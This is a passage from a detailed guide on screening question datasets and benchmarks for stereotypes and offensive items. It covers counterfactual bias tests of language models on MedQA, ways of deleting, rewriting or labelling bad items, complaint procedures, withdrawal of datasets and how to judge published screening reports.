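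The programme also asked examinees, in the survey that follows each computer-based exam, whether any portrayal of a patient or doctor had promoted stereotypes. This is an easy way to hear from people who have just read the material closely. But each examinee sees too few questions to notice a pattern like the one in the 12 sarcoidosis questions, and a "yes" does not by itself identify the question at fault.

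A Patient Characteristics Advisory Panel of eight doctors started work in July 2021. USMLE (2022) describes its task as helping to ensure that exams portray patients fairly, accurately and without stereotypes. The programme was also setting up a more structured way to answer inquiries about test questions. The committee directory for 2024 lists the same eight people as the panel's members (USMLE, 2025).

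The review was originally due to end between late 2022 and late 2023, but its result was still unclear in 2026. NBME's *2025/2026 Annual Transparency Report* (2026) discusses question drafts written by AI and a new study of what doctors do in practice, but it does not mention the review or the survey answers about stereotypes. The practice study, which USMLE (2026) announced in June, is a separate project to check that the exam covers the right knowledge and skills. The programme may have finished the review and improved many questions, but these documents do not show how many it examined, changed or removed.

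Even a thorough review would not have cleaned MedQA. The dataset came out within about a year of the announcement, and changes to the live exam do not alter existing copies of its questions.

### Changing only the patient

Developers use MedQA mainly to measure how accurately models answer medical questions, but researchers have also altered its questions to test models for bias. In this method, called counterfactual testing, they change only the patient's race or sex in a question and check whether the model's answer changes. If the change does not affect the right answer, a model that answers one version correctly and the other wrongly has been influenced by an irrelevant detail.

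In *DiversityMedQA*, Rawat, Moon and colleagues (2024) started with the 1,273 questions in MedQA's American test set. They used GPT-4 to filter out questions whose answers might depend on the patient's sex or ethnicity. After further cleaning and adding questions from the training set, they had 1,041 questions for sex and 1,068 for ethnicity. They swapped every gendered detail in the sex questions. To the ethnicity questions, they added an opening line giving the patient's ethnicity, with a separate version for each of five groups. Five models answered every question five times.

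Four of the models showed no significant differences. The fifth, Llama3-8B, answered 35.1 per cent of the original questions correctly, but only 29.2 per cent when the patient was African. It scored 36.1 per cent when the patient was Caucasian, so the added line alone does not explain the drop. The team reports a z-score of 6.4 for the difference between the original and African versions, but seems to have treated all five answers to each question as independent. With one answer per question, the z-score would be about 2.9, which is still significant.

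Ahmed and Sadka also found little bias when they tested another small model, Mistral 7B. They used fixed rules to vary the patient's sex, race or age in MedQA questions, which gave 4,659 items. Accuracy differed by less than 4 percentage points between versions, and no difference was significant. But they calculated that the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 5.7 points or more, so they may have missed a smaller bias.

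Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AMQA*, found much larger gaps. They selected 801 of the same 1,273 questions and removed all references to the patient's race, sex and income. Language models then wrote six versions of each question, one each for a Black, White, female, male, low-income and high-income patient. If a version did not change the answer of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, the system rewrote it up to twice. Four people, two of them with medical training, checked the results.

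GPT-4.1 was the least biased of the five models they compared, but was still 14.9 percentage points more accurate for White patients than for Black patients. Its accuracy differed by 10.9 points between men and women and by 13.2 points between high- and low-income patients. Qwen-Max had the largest gaps, including 29.1 points for race. In a later version of the study, where the dataset is called FairMedQA, the team tested 12 models and reported gaps of 3 to 19 points.

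These results seem to contradict those of Rawat and colleagues, but the tests change different things. The table compares the accuracy of the same two models for White and Black patients. It includes CPV, a dataset that Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz built from clinical cases in a medical journal for *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*.

| Dataset | What differs between the versions | Gap, GPT-4 Turbo | Gap, GPT-4o |
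|---|---|---:|---:|
| DiversityMedQA | One line giving ethnicity | 1.2 points | 0.4 points |
| CPV | The patient's race | 1.1 points | 4.2 points |
| AMQA | Race and an invented background | 20.1 points | 18.7 points |

In DiversityMedQA, both models did slightly better on the Black versions. AMQA can add extensive background to a question. One original question is about a man who loses some hearing after chemotherapy. The White version places him in a rich suburb and a nationally recognised cancer centre, makes him heterosexual, and adds that he had a hearing test before treatment. The Black version makes him bisexual. If a model answers the two versions differently, nobody can tell whether race was the reason.

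AMQA is therefore best understood as a stress test. It shows that irrelevant social details can mislead a model, which matters because real medical notes are full of them. The results don't establish that the word "Black" alone lowers GPT-4.1's score by about 15 points. AMQA also rewrote the versions that failed to mislead a model, which probably made the gaps larger than they would be with ordinary notes.

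Vals AI's *MedQA* describes a related test in which GPT-4o inserted racial stereotypes into 2,000 questions. In one question, doctors perceive a Black patient as hostile. OpenAI's o1 had the highest overall score on MedQA, 96.5 per cent, but did significantly worse for every group when stereotypes were added. Vals AI has since stopped running MedQA on new models because nearly all of them score above 95 per cent. With so few errors, differences in accuracy between groups are hard to detect. These public questions may also be in the models' training data, so models may give memorised answers whatever the patient's race.

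### What an accuracy gap can hide

The gap between two versions is a difference between two kinds of changed answer:

gap = share correct only in version A − share correct only in version B.

GPT-4.1 answered 16.2 per cent of the AMQA questions correctly only in the White version. Since the gap was 14.9 points, it must have answered about 1.3 per cent correctly only in the Black version. Nearly all the changes favoured the White version, which is strong evidence of a systematic effect.

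A gap of zero is less informative. If a model answers 60 of 1,000 questions correctly only when the patient is White and another 60 only when the patient is Black, its accuracy is the same for both groups, but 120 answers have changed. Some of these changes may be random, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. A tester should therefore also run the same version of each question twice and report how often the answer changes.

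A model's reasoning can change even when its answer doesn't. In *MedEqualQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) changed only the patient's pronouns and compared GPT-4.1's explanations. The explanations were very similar overall, but sometimes cited different risk factors or guidelines for the same diagnosis. A doctor who relied on them could treat two patients differently when their cases differ only in pronouns.

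### Why this tests the model and not the dataset

Llama3-8B and GPT-4o answered the same DiversityMedQA questions, but only Llama3-8B showed a significant bias, so the difference must lie in the models. A model can learn to use race as a shortcut from any of its training data, and a good result may only mean that its developers trained it not to. Neither result shows whether MedQA's own questions link race to disease.

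Preparing the questions for these tests also removes the evidence a dataset screener needs. Rawat and colleagues left out questions that already mentioned ethnicity, and Xiao and colleagues deleted the original references to race. If MedQA contained the 12 sarcoidosis questions, neither test would show that all the patients in them were Black.

Both teams also had to decide which answers could depend on race, a question on which medical experts disagree. Rawat and colleagues used GPT-4 to remove questions where ethnicity might matter, and it rejected 608 of the 1,273. Xiao and colleagues removed only 472 for any reason, including questions without a patient and questions that needed a picture, so they must have kept at least 136 that GPT-4 had rejected. Rawat and colleagues had no medical professionals on their team and acknowledge that some unsuitable questions may remain. Someone screening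 MedQA itself could start by reading the 608 rejected questions.

A screener can test a dataset for shortcuts by training a simple classifier on half of the questions to predict the diagnosis from the patient's race, sex and age alone, then trying it on the other half. If the classifier does clearly better than always guessing the most common diagnosis, the dataset links those characteristics to disease. Some links will be legitimate, such as pregnancy in women, so a medical expert has to read the questions behind the strongest links.

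A developer can use counterfactual testing to measure a dataset's effect by training two copies of the same model, one with the dataset and one without it, and giving both the same altered questions. A larger gap in the copy trained with the dataset would suggest that the dataset added to the bias. The developer should repeat the training several times, because two copies can differ by chance even when trained on the same data.

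## Removing or correcting questions, before release and after complaints

Once reviewers confirm that an item is bad, the team has to decide whether to correct or remove it. Before release, the team can easily change anything because nobody has copied the file or published scores based on it. After release, every change makes old copies and scores harder to compare with new ones.

### Four remedies

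Deleting a question is quick, but it shrinks the dataset. If the fault is in a passage shared by several questions, the dataset may lose four questions instead of one. Deleting many questions may also remove much of what the dataset contains about a minority's history.

Rewriting a question keeps it in the dataset but can change its difficulty. In the item about the trader who locked his cart, a writer could replace the option about thieving hill villagers with "Because the cart was on fire," but hardly anyone would choose that, so the question might become easier. The new option has to be wrong and about as tempting as the old one, and someone who knows the subject must check the answer key again. A team cannot rewrite a historical quotation without falsifying it, and some licences forbid altered copies. Rewriting is most efficient where many items share the same text. In ScienceQA, correcting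 one lecture would correct about 68 items on average.

Rewriting can also reduce a skew that deletion cannot. If all 300 nurses in a dataset are women and all 300 engineers are men, deleting 100 of the nurse problems still leaves every nurse a woman. Changing the names and pronouns in 150 problems about each job would give an even split in both.

A label is an extra field in the file that names the problem with an item, so that users can leave the item out. It suits items that are harmful only in some uses, such as a question about spider bites that might upset a child in an exam. However, the item stays in the dataset unless the user removes it, and the label is lost if someone copies only the questions and answers into another file.

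For *ProtoQA*, Boratko, Li and colleagues (2020) collected questions from fan websites of *Family Feud*, an American game show in which contestants guess the most common answers to a survey, and kept 9,762 for training models. They moved a small number from the main file to a separate one because these linked a trait to a group, as in "name something little boys love to build models of". Their written criteria exclude questions whose right answer depends on stereotypes about what each gender does, and questions about what one gender would be proud or embarrassed to do. They also searched for questions about race, sexual orientation, religion and national origin, but found none.

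They chose narrow criteria for removal and listed the kinds of biased question they could not remove consistently. For example, some questions assume that women are attracted to men, and many have answers that would differ outside the United States. Users of the main file therefore know some of the biases that remain in it.

Keeping removed questions in a separate file lets researchers study the stereotypes and check the team's decisions, while other users get the cleaner dataset by default. But the file also puts the worst items in one place for anyone who wants to misuse them. A team should share slurs and pornographic text only on request, and it must never keep sexual images of children for this purpose.

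The best remedy usually depends on the category of the fault. These suggestions use the categories in the sample criteria.

| Category | Usual remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pornographic content | Delete | The question rarely has enough value to justify rewriting it |
| Slur | Rewrite, or restore the speaker's name if the extraction software dropped it | An attributed quotation may be acceptable |
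| Demeaning claim | Rewrite the sentence or answer option | The rest of the item is often sound |
| Stereotype | Rewrite, or move to a separate file | Some questions make no sense without the stereotype |
| Group set apart | Rewrite | Replacing "our" with the country's name may be enough |
| Upsetting detail | Label | The harm depends on who reads the item |
| Unneeded knowledge | Add the missing fact | A card question becomes fair once it describes the deck |

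### How changes affect scores

Suppose a model answers 850 of 1,000 test questions correctly, or 85 per cent, and the team then deletes 20 bad items. If the model had answered all 20 correctly, its new score is 830 / 980, or 84.7 per cent. If it had answered all 20 wrongly, the new score is 850 / 980, or 86.7 per cent. With c for the number of correct answers, n for the number of questions and k for the number of deleted items, the new score lies between

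(c − k) / (n − k) and c / (n − k),

provided the model had at least k right answers and k wrong ones.

A change of this size can reverse the order of two models. Suppose a second model had 845 correct answers and got all 20 deleted items wrong. Its score would rise from 84.5 to 86.2 per cent, while the first model's could fall to 84.7. A reversal is most likely when the answer keys mark stereotypes as correct, because a model that rejects one stereotype will probably reject the others.

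If the team publishes the ID numbers of the deleted items, anyone who has saved a model's answers can recalculate its score. But the model has to answer any rewritten items again.

The team can also leave the original unchanged and publish the corrections beside it. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2025) did this for MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Fourteen experts examined 100 questions from each subject and recorded faults such as wrong answer keys, unclear wording and more than one correct answer. They found faults in more than 9 per cent of these 5,700 questions. Because the subjects differ in size, the estimate for the whole of MMLU is lower, at 6.49 per cent. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 per cent of the questions examined. In one Virology question, the answer marked correct for the best way to prevent Ebola outbreaks is to send American and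 European army teams to West Africa.

The team published its results as a separate dataset, MMLU-Redux, which labels the faults without replacing the original answers, so users can calculate a model's score with and without the faulty questions. In Virology, Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on all the questions but first on the sound ones. The paper also reports that GPT-4 scored 0.91 on all the questions in Human Sexuality and 0.43 on the sound ones, which must be a mistake because it is possible only if at least 84 per cent of the questions are faulty.

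Publishing corrections beside the original dataset works well for wrong answer keys but poorly for slurs or pornography, because the harmful items stay online in the original.

### A procedure for complaints

Screening always misses some items, so a dataset needs a way for users to report them. A sound procedure has seven steps:

1. The team opens a public page for reports, and a private address for people who do not want to complain in public. It asks for the item's number, the version of the dataset, and the words or part of the picture at fault.
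2. It acknowledges each report within a few days and gives a date for the decision. If the report concerns pornography or a slur, the team hides the item in the meantime.
3. Two reviewers who did not approve the item before release judge it by the written criteria and record a reason.
4. If they uphold the complaint, the team searches for similar items.
5. It corrects the file and gives it a new version number.
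6. It records the decision in a public log.
7. Anyone who disagrees can appeal to a person who did not make the first decision.

A complaint usually concerns only the item a reader happened to see, so the team should also check other items with the same passage, source or writer, and search for rewordings of the same phrase. In SimpleQA, for example, a complaint about one question on the founding of a Colombian municipality should have prompted a check of the other 116 by the same contributor.

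*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends assigning a new version number and recording the change whenever a data file changes. It also recommends naming a contact for each dataset. Without version numbers, two people can report different scores on what they think is the same test and not know that one used the corrected file.

The log should let outsiders follow each decision without repeating the harmful text. These entries are invented.

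| Report | Item | Category | Decision | Similar items found | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| 14 | H-0412 | Demeaning claim | Upheld: rewrote option C | 3 | 1.2 |
| 15 | B-1177 | Pornographic content | Rejected: labelled anatomy drawing | – | – |
| 16 | M-2093 | Upsetting detail | Upheld: added a label | 11 | 1.3 |

Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models, publishes the text of legal complaints in a public log, *takedown-notices*, which is sorted by year and has an index. Art of Problem Solving (2025), an American mathematics education company, complained about a dataset that had copied its problems, and its complaint quotes two of them in full with their solutions. Republishing mathematics problems this way does no harm, but republishing a complaint that quotes slurs would spread the slurs again.

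The dataset team should let people appeal if it rejected their complaint or if they think it removed a good question. According to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*, Hugging Face users can object to a copyright removal, and the site may then restore the material unless the claimant starts legal action within 14 business days. Courts seldom settle disputes about stereotypes, so the dataset team needs to name someone to decide those appeals.

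Many datasets offer only an email address for complaints. For a small dataset, this may be enough to get errors corrected, but users cannot see whether others have reported the same item, whether the team agreed, or whether anyone still reads the messages. Academic addresses often stop working when a researcher changes jobs.

Some datasets have no plan for corrections. Sánchez Salido, Morante and colleagues (2024) describe one of these, UNED-ACCESS 2024, in *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams*. It contains 1,003 entrance exam questions from a Spanish university. In their dataset statement, they list "Offensive/sensitive data: none" and say that they foresee no maintenance. They mention a manual check for spelling, OCR and formula errors, but not for offensive content. They keep the questions private so that models cannot train on the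 answers, which is a good reason, but it also means that outsiders can neither verify that the set has no offensive content nor report a bad item. But a correction would be unusually effective, since there should be no outside copies to correct.

### Why few complaints prove little

A lack of complaints is sometimes taken as evidence that a dataset is clean. For this to be good evidence, people must read the items, notice the faults and take the trouble to report them. With r for the chance that one reader does both of the last two, and m for the number of readers, the chance of at least one report is

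1 − (1 − r)ᵐ.

If each reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a bad item and 200 people read it, the chance that at least one of them reports it is about 18 per cent. In a dataset with 50 bad items, about 41 would go unreported. These numbers are invented, but many items in training sets probably have far fewer than 200 readers, because developers can train a model on a file without reading it.

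Even huge numbers of readers may not be enough to get harmful content removed quickly. In May 2022, users of the Chinese social network Weibo drew attention to illustrations in primary-school mathematics textbooks from the People's Education Press, a state-run publisher. *Crude, Ugly and Pro-American?* (Ramzy, 2022) describes pictures of a boy pulling up a girl's dress, another with his hands across a girl's chest, and boys with bulges in their trousers. Chinese news reports said that the illustrations had been approved in 2013, so they had been in use for nearly a decade, in books that children, parents and teachers looked at every school day. If anyone complained privately during that time, the pictures still stayed in the books.

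The publisher first announced that it was redrawing some illustrations to improve their artistic quality, then apologised two days later. The education ministry then extended its inspection to all textbooks from primary school to university. One widely supported public complaint achieved more in a week than ordinary use had in nine years. A complaints channel is therefore useful, but relying on one can leave harmful content in use for years before anyone acts.

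A complaint can also show that an earlier correction failed. The education news site Chalkbeat reports that Ruben Brosbe, a teacher in Harlem, noticed a passage about the Confederate general Robert E. Lee in a practice test his fifth-grade pupils were taking. It said that Lee "claimed that he didn't like it that slavery existed" and that his wife showed "genuine concern" for the people the family enslaved. Brosbe considered the passage very biased and wrote about it on his blog, linking to it on the publisher's website. The link stopped working after a reporter asked the publisher, Curriculum Associates, for comment.

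The publisher said that its own review had flagged the passage the previous autumn and that new materials no longer contained it, but nobody had withdrawn the copies already in schools. Complaints can also identify content that written criteria may miss. This passage contains no slur, and it acknowledges that Lee treated enslaved people as property, so it does not clearly fit any category in the sample criteria. When reviewers find such a complaint convincing, they should add a rule to the criteria and apply it to the whole dataset.

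Brosbe was well placed to complain because he was reading closely, knew the history and had a blog. His pupils, most of them Black or Hispanic, were busy with the test, and he could not discuss the passage with them while they took it. People whom a dataset demeans may never see it, may not read its language, or may not know where to report it. Asking every reader, as the American medical licensing exam does in its survey, reaches more of these people than waiting for complaints.

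Users of datasets seem to report mostly technical problems. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) collected 221 cases for *DCA-Bench*, which tests whether AI systems can find faults in datasets. The cases were based on problems that people had reported on eight dataset platforms. The team tagged 197 as problems with the data, such as wrong or missing values, but only 10 as ethical or legal risks, and considered 2 of those possibly biased. These shares are at best a rough guide, since the team selected cases that suited its test. Still, the pattern is plausible because a wrong value is more likely than a demeaning answer option to spoil a user's results.

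Even obvious slurs can stay in a famous dataset for years. ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, came out in 2009. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) reports that ImageNet's creators judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive, and removed over 600,000 pictures in 2019, after outside criticism. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) notes that people would already have found the labels offensive in 2009. It suggests that the criticism came late because the public had since become more concerned about such datasets, researchers could publish critical work more easily, and ideas about dataset makers' duties had changed.

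### When a campaign uses the channel

The Chinese complaints soon went far beyond the sexualised pictures. China Digital Times' *Lessons to be Drawn From China's Textbook Controversy* (2022) describes critics who saw the American flag in children's clothes, and others who thought that a man making a sugar-coated snack was holding a gun. Some attacked the illustrator's old art school because its emblem supposedly showed a kneeling man with a fork, which they took as a tribute to the West. Some complaints were themselves demeaning. They mocked the drawn children as looking like people with Down syndrome, and an organisation for autistic people asked the critics to stop.

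A question dataset could attract a similar campaign against, say, every item that mentions evolution or a family with two mothers. Giving in would skew the dataset by removing items that break none of the team's criteria. The team should therefore count identical messages about an item as one complaint, make one decision per item however many people complain, and require each report to identify the words or part of the picture at fault.

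If hundreds of people independently object to something the criteria allow, the criteria may be wrong. The team should then review the criteria with members of the groups concerned. If the criteria change, the team should apply the new version to all items, including those nobody complained about. The log should not name question writers or complainants, because they may become targets of a campaign, as the Chinese illustrator did.

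### Why deletion does not reach copies

When a team deletes an item, it changes only its own copy of the dataset. People who downloaded the earlier version still have the item, and larger collections that include the dataset may still contain it.

The best evidence on withdrawing datasets comes from two collections of pictures of people, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, which their creators withdrew in 2019 after criticism over privacy. Peng and colleagues sampled about a fifth of the papers citing these datasets or others derived from them, and found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in papers published in 2020. This suggests about 270 and 365 uses in all, and the true numbers may be higher because the team could not find every derived dataset. Most of the uses were through derived datasets. The team also found 20 collections of code that included models already trained on MS-Celeb-1M,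 and deleting every copy of the pictures would not affect those models.

Poor communication probably made this worse. The creators removed both datasets from their websites without posting an explanation there or telling people to stop using them. Luccioni and colleagues examined six withdrawn or partly withdrawn datasets and found that only the creators of Tiny Images had publicly asked users to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. Its creators had withdrawn the whole dataset because the pictures were too small for people to find the offensive ones reliably. But CIFAR-10, a popular dataset derived from Tiny Images, remained in use.

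Question datasets are much smaller than picture collections and at least as easy to copy. The best example of removal after a complaint is a copyright dispute over MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems. In January 2025, Art of Problem Solving told Hugging Face that over 10,000 of these closely matched problems on its own learning platform. *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset* shows that Hugging Face disabled the dataset but kept its description online with a link to the complaint. This is better than an empty page because users can find out what happened.

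The problems stayed in use. Inspect Evals' *MATH*, part of a collection of ready-made tests for language models, has a notice about the removal and now uses another copy, MATH-lighteval. Other software stopped working. In a GitHub discussion started by Chenxi622, a user was still asking in February for someone to repair the tests that depended on the missing file. A company with a legal claim and a strong commercial interest could not remove every copy, so a complaint about a stereotype is unlikely to do so.

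Art of Problem Solving had found further copies by searching for datasets that had similar names or mentioned MATH in their descriptions. It also asked Hugging Face to trace renamed copies, which this kind of search would miss. A dataset team can look for renamed copies by searching for the text of a few distinctive questions.

The team can also make it easier for others to correct their own copies. It should give each item a permanent number, never reuse that number, and publish a list of the numbers it has withdrawn. If a copy has lost the numbers, the team can provide a fingerprint of each withdrawn question, which is a short code that software calculates from the text. Anyone can then calculate the codes for their own file and delete the matches, and the list doesn't have to repeat any harmful text. A single extra space changes the code, so the team must explain how to standardise spaces,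 capitals and punctuation first. Rewritten questions will still not match, and people with an old copy can use the list to find the worst items in it.

Luccioni and colleagues recommend that the creators of a withdrawn dataset give their reasons, contact known users, name the derived datasets affected and allow appeals. They also want rules for access to the withdrawn data, which people may still need as evidence or for research. For a question dataset, this could mean keeping old versions offline and giving them to researchers who need to reproduce an earlier result. The public page for the old version should stay up, with a notice of what changed and a link to the new version, because many users will arrive from papers written years earlier.

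## Reporting a screening and judging other people's reports

Most people who use a dataset know about its screening only from the sentence or two that its makers published, and often the makers published nothing. Kraft and colleagues, for example, found no measure of toxicity in any of 30 benchmark papers. The statements that do exist support very different conclusions.

### Five published statements

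Sánchez Salido and colleagues report "none" for offensive or sensitive data in their Spanish entrance exam questions, but this does not show whether anyone looked for any. Their description of the translation process is better evidence. A professional translator put every question into English without translation software and discussed doubtful terms with the team, so at least one person read all the questions closely and would probably have mentioned pornography or a slur. The translator is less likely to have mentioned a mild stereotype, because a translator's job is to translate it accurately.

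The word "sensitive" is also unclear. "None" is quite plausible if it means personal data, but hard to believe if it means topics that might upset someone, because the set has 248 psychology and 119 biology questions, and exams in these subjects usually cover mental illness and reproduction.

Wu, Hui and colleagues (2023) state in *Conic10K* that they checked all their data by hand to avoid inappropriate information. Their dataset has 10,861 Chinese high-school problems about ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas. The claim is credible because two annotators had to work through each problem to write it in a formal notation, and a third person then compared their versions. But the team doesn't define "inappropriate" or report how many problems it removed for that reason. The data would likely be clean even without a check, since problems about ellipses seldom mention people. The same claim about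 a set of history questions, which often do, would need much more support.

Three people per problem still missed some mistakes. The team later trained a language model on the annotations, looked at where its output differed from them, and corrected another 2 per cent of the data. These mistakes were in the notation, which the annotators had been concentrating on, so they could easily have missed faults that were not their main task.

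In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025) report that their mathematics data contain no offensive content and that they reviewed "the datasets" manually, but it is unclear which datasets they mean. Their own method uses four problems with 600 model-written critiques each, which a small team could read. They also trained models for comparison on a public set of about 40,900 problems, which would take one person about 340 hours to read at 30 seconds per problem. They may have read all of that set, a sample, or none.

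Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues (2023) make a weaker claim in *OpenWebMath*. They do not expect their 6.3 million web pages about mathematics to be offensive, but they give no guarantee because their filters may be imperfect. The pages are not drawn from textbooks, but developers use them for similar training.

This answer is honest, but it could give the impression that the filters were designed to catch offensive content. According to the team's outline, they select well-written English pages that contain mathematics, then remove duplicates. People also inspected pages from the most common websites and removed poor sites. A forum post with a good proof and a racist joke could pass every stage. Readers learn that the team expects few problems, but not how many there are. Reading 300 random pages would have taken about a week, and if all were clean, the upper limit on the share of pages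 with problems would have been about 1 per cent, or 63,000 pages.

Fernandez and colleagues at least name their screening methods for SyllabusQA, but they give no numbers. They also left the paid workers' account IDs out of the file to protect the workers' privacy, so a user who finds an offensive item can't look for others by the same person. Giving each worker a random number would allow that search without revealing who the worker is.

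| Dataset | Reported result | Reported check for offensive content | Items read |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNED-ACCESS 2024 | None | No check described | Not stated |
| Conic10K | Not stated | By hand | All |
| Data used by Wang and colleagues | None | By hand | Unclear |
| OpenWebMath | None expected, no guarantee | Quality filters only | Not stated |
| SyllabusQA | Not stated | By hand and by software | Some from each worker |

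None of the five teams defines what it counted as offensive or inappropriate. All five statements are in an appendix or an ethics statement, so the back of a paper is a good place to look for them.

### Datasheets and the Responsible NLP Checklist

Paster and colleagues completed a datasheet, a questionnaire about a dataset's origin, content and upkeep, following Gebru and colleagues' framework *Datasheets for Datasets*. One question they answered was whether the data, if viewed directly, might be "offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety".

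The question is broad enough to cover a spider bite, but it is about the effect of seeing the data, so the makers of a dataset in which every nurse is a woman could truthfully answer "no". They could also answer "no" without having checked, because the question doesn't cover how anyone examined the data. In answer to the datasheet's separate questions about upkeep, Paster and colleagues give an email address but state that they have no list of errors and plan no updates. They accept that offensive pages may exist but offer no way to get them removed.

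Authors who submit papers to the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP) fill in the Responsible NLP Checklist. In item B4, they state whether their paper discusses how they checked the data for offensive content or information that identifies people, and how they protected or anonymised it. If they answer "yes", they must cite the relevant section.

B4 is about the check itself, so it fills a gap in the datasheet. However, it combines two subjects, so a team that removed people's names but never looked for slurs could still answer "yes". Authors can also complete both forms correctly without giving their criteria, how many items they read or how many they found to be bad. Item B5 comes closer to social bias, because it covers documentation of a dataset's content, including the demographic groups represented.

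### How authors fill in the checklist

EMNLP, a major NLP conference, published the checklists of the papers it accepted in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 3,214 of them in August 2026 for *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* The main track accounted for 1,809, and the other 1,405 came from Findings, a second track that generally takes papers with a narrower contribution or a less thorough evaluation.

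The checklists were PDF files, and an early attempt to extract the answers was only about 75 per cent accurate because the software misread ticked boxes or lost the authors' explanations. Jinnath and Zhao then converted each file into both text and images, and used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to extract the explanations from the text and the ticks from the images. They checked the results for 71 papers against the original files and found three errors in 2,911 entries, so extraction errors are unlikely to have affected the findings much.

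Part B covers the code, datasets and models that a team used or created. B4 had the fewest "yes" answers and the most "not applicable" answers in that part. Jinnath and Zhao suggest that most teams either had data that did not need anonymising or had not checked.

"Not applicable" can be the right answer for a team that releases only a program, since it has to fill in part B but has no data to check. It is risky for a team using a well-known public dataset to assume that the original makers checked it, since the papers for ScienceQA, GSM8K and MMLU do not discuss bias or toxicity. A team that publishes exam questions has data to check, so "not applicable" is wrong.

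Authors who answer "no" to an item in a part that applies to their work are supposed to explain why. The main track had 2,074 such answers. Jinnath and Zhao report that 44.9 per cent of the explanations were inadequate; 213 were empty and 721 had one to ten words. This figure covers the whole checklist, so it shows how carefully authors fill in the form but not how many skipped the check for offensive content.

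Word count is also a crude measure of quality. The answer "We used only public arithmetic problems, which mention no people" gives a clear reason but counts as inadequate because it has only ten words. "We did not consider this question relevant to the contribution of our paper" explains nothing, yet passes with thirteen. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge this weakness but still recommend a minimum word count for future checklists, which authors could easily meet by padding. Splitting B4 into one question about privacy and another about offensive content would probably be more useful.

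Jinnath and Zhao found that some papers cite their limitations section for the item on risks even though that section discusses only technical details. They did not systematically test whether the sections cited for a "yes" address the question, so readers should look up the section cited for B4 before relying on a "yes".

The study also found that some authors contradict themselves on their checklists, for example by answering that they used no datasets, code or models and then that they documented them. In the abstract, the share of checklists with such contradictions is 6 per cent, but in the body of the paper it is 15.5 per cent for main-track papers (281 of 1,809) and 18.1 per cent for Findings. The figures in the body are better to cite because it is clear which papers they cover and they match the paper's table.

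### Whether European law requires more

The data rules in the European Union's AI Act apply to AI systems, not to datasets as such. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal introduction to the Act, lists data quality and governance among the duties of providers of high-risk systems. Under Article 10, these duties cover training, validation and test data. Publishing a collection of exam questions does not by itself make anyone such a provider, so the collection's makers would normally have no duties under this article.

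The position changes if a company uses the questions to build a system for a high-risk purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring as an example. A company that trained or tested a scoring system on the dataset would be responsible for the quality of that data, and would probably ask the makers how they screened it. A system that only writes practice questions is less clearly covered, so its provider would need legal advice.

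A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act would therefore not apply to a university that uses the questions only to compare models for a study.

The duties for exam scoring start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Older guides may give 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

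The delay happened partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance. By October 2026, they had published only one, on quality management. No such standard yet exists for checking training data, so dataset makers have to decide for themselves what a good report contains.

### A model statement

A useful statement can be short. This one is for an invented dataset called SchoolQ:

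> We screened SchoolQ 1.0 (20,000 English items, no pictures) for pornographic content, slurs, demeaning claims and stereotypes, using the attached criteria (version 1.1). A 350-entry word list (version 3) and Detoxify 0.5.2 (unbiased model, threshold 0.1) flagged 1,034 items. Two trained teachers independently read these and 1,000 random unflagged items, and a third settled disagreements. The first two teachers' kappa on the flagged items was 0.67. The review confirmed 36 bad items, all of them flagged: 21 stereotypes, 9 demeaning claims and 6 slurs. We rewrote 30 and deleted 6. Because the teachers found 24 of 30 planted faults, we estimate that up to 80 bad items remain (95 per cent limit). Appendix B counts women and men by job. You can report problems at the address below, and we publish every decision.

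At 30 seconds per item, each of the two teachers would need about 17 hours to do the reading behind this statement. An appendix should give the counts used to calculate kappa. In this example, both teachers flagged 26 items, only the first flagged 9, only the second flagged 15, and neither flagged 984. The third reader upheld the flags on 10 of the 24 disputed items, which, added to the 26 that both teachers flagged, gives the total of 36.

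A reader can also check the estimate of 80. The teachers found no bad items in their sample of 1,000 from the 18,966 unflagged ones. With a detection rate of 80 per cent, the upper limit is

3 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.375 per cent,

or about 71 items. Among the flagged items they found 36, which at the same rate suggests that there were 45 and that they missed 9. Together this makes 80.

The estimate depends heavily on the detection rate. With only 30 planted faults, the true rate could be as low as 61 per cent, in which case about 115 bad items could remain. Readers who doubt the team's figure can substitute their own, which they could not do if the team had reported only "none".

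### Questions for judging a report

These questions apply to any report on a screening, including one that consists of a single sentence:

- What did the team count as bad, and has it published the criteria?
- Did anyone look for such content, or were they checking spelling, answers or general quality?
- How many items did people read, and how did the team choose them?
- Which tools, versions and thresholds did the team use, and do they suit the language and subject?
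- How often did the readers agree before discussing their verdicts, and how many planted faults did they find?
- How many bad items did the team find in each category, and what did it do with them?
- How many could remain, and does the estimate allow for faults that the readers missed?
- Did anyone count which groups appear across the dataset, and in what roles?
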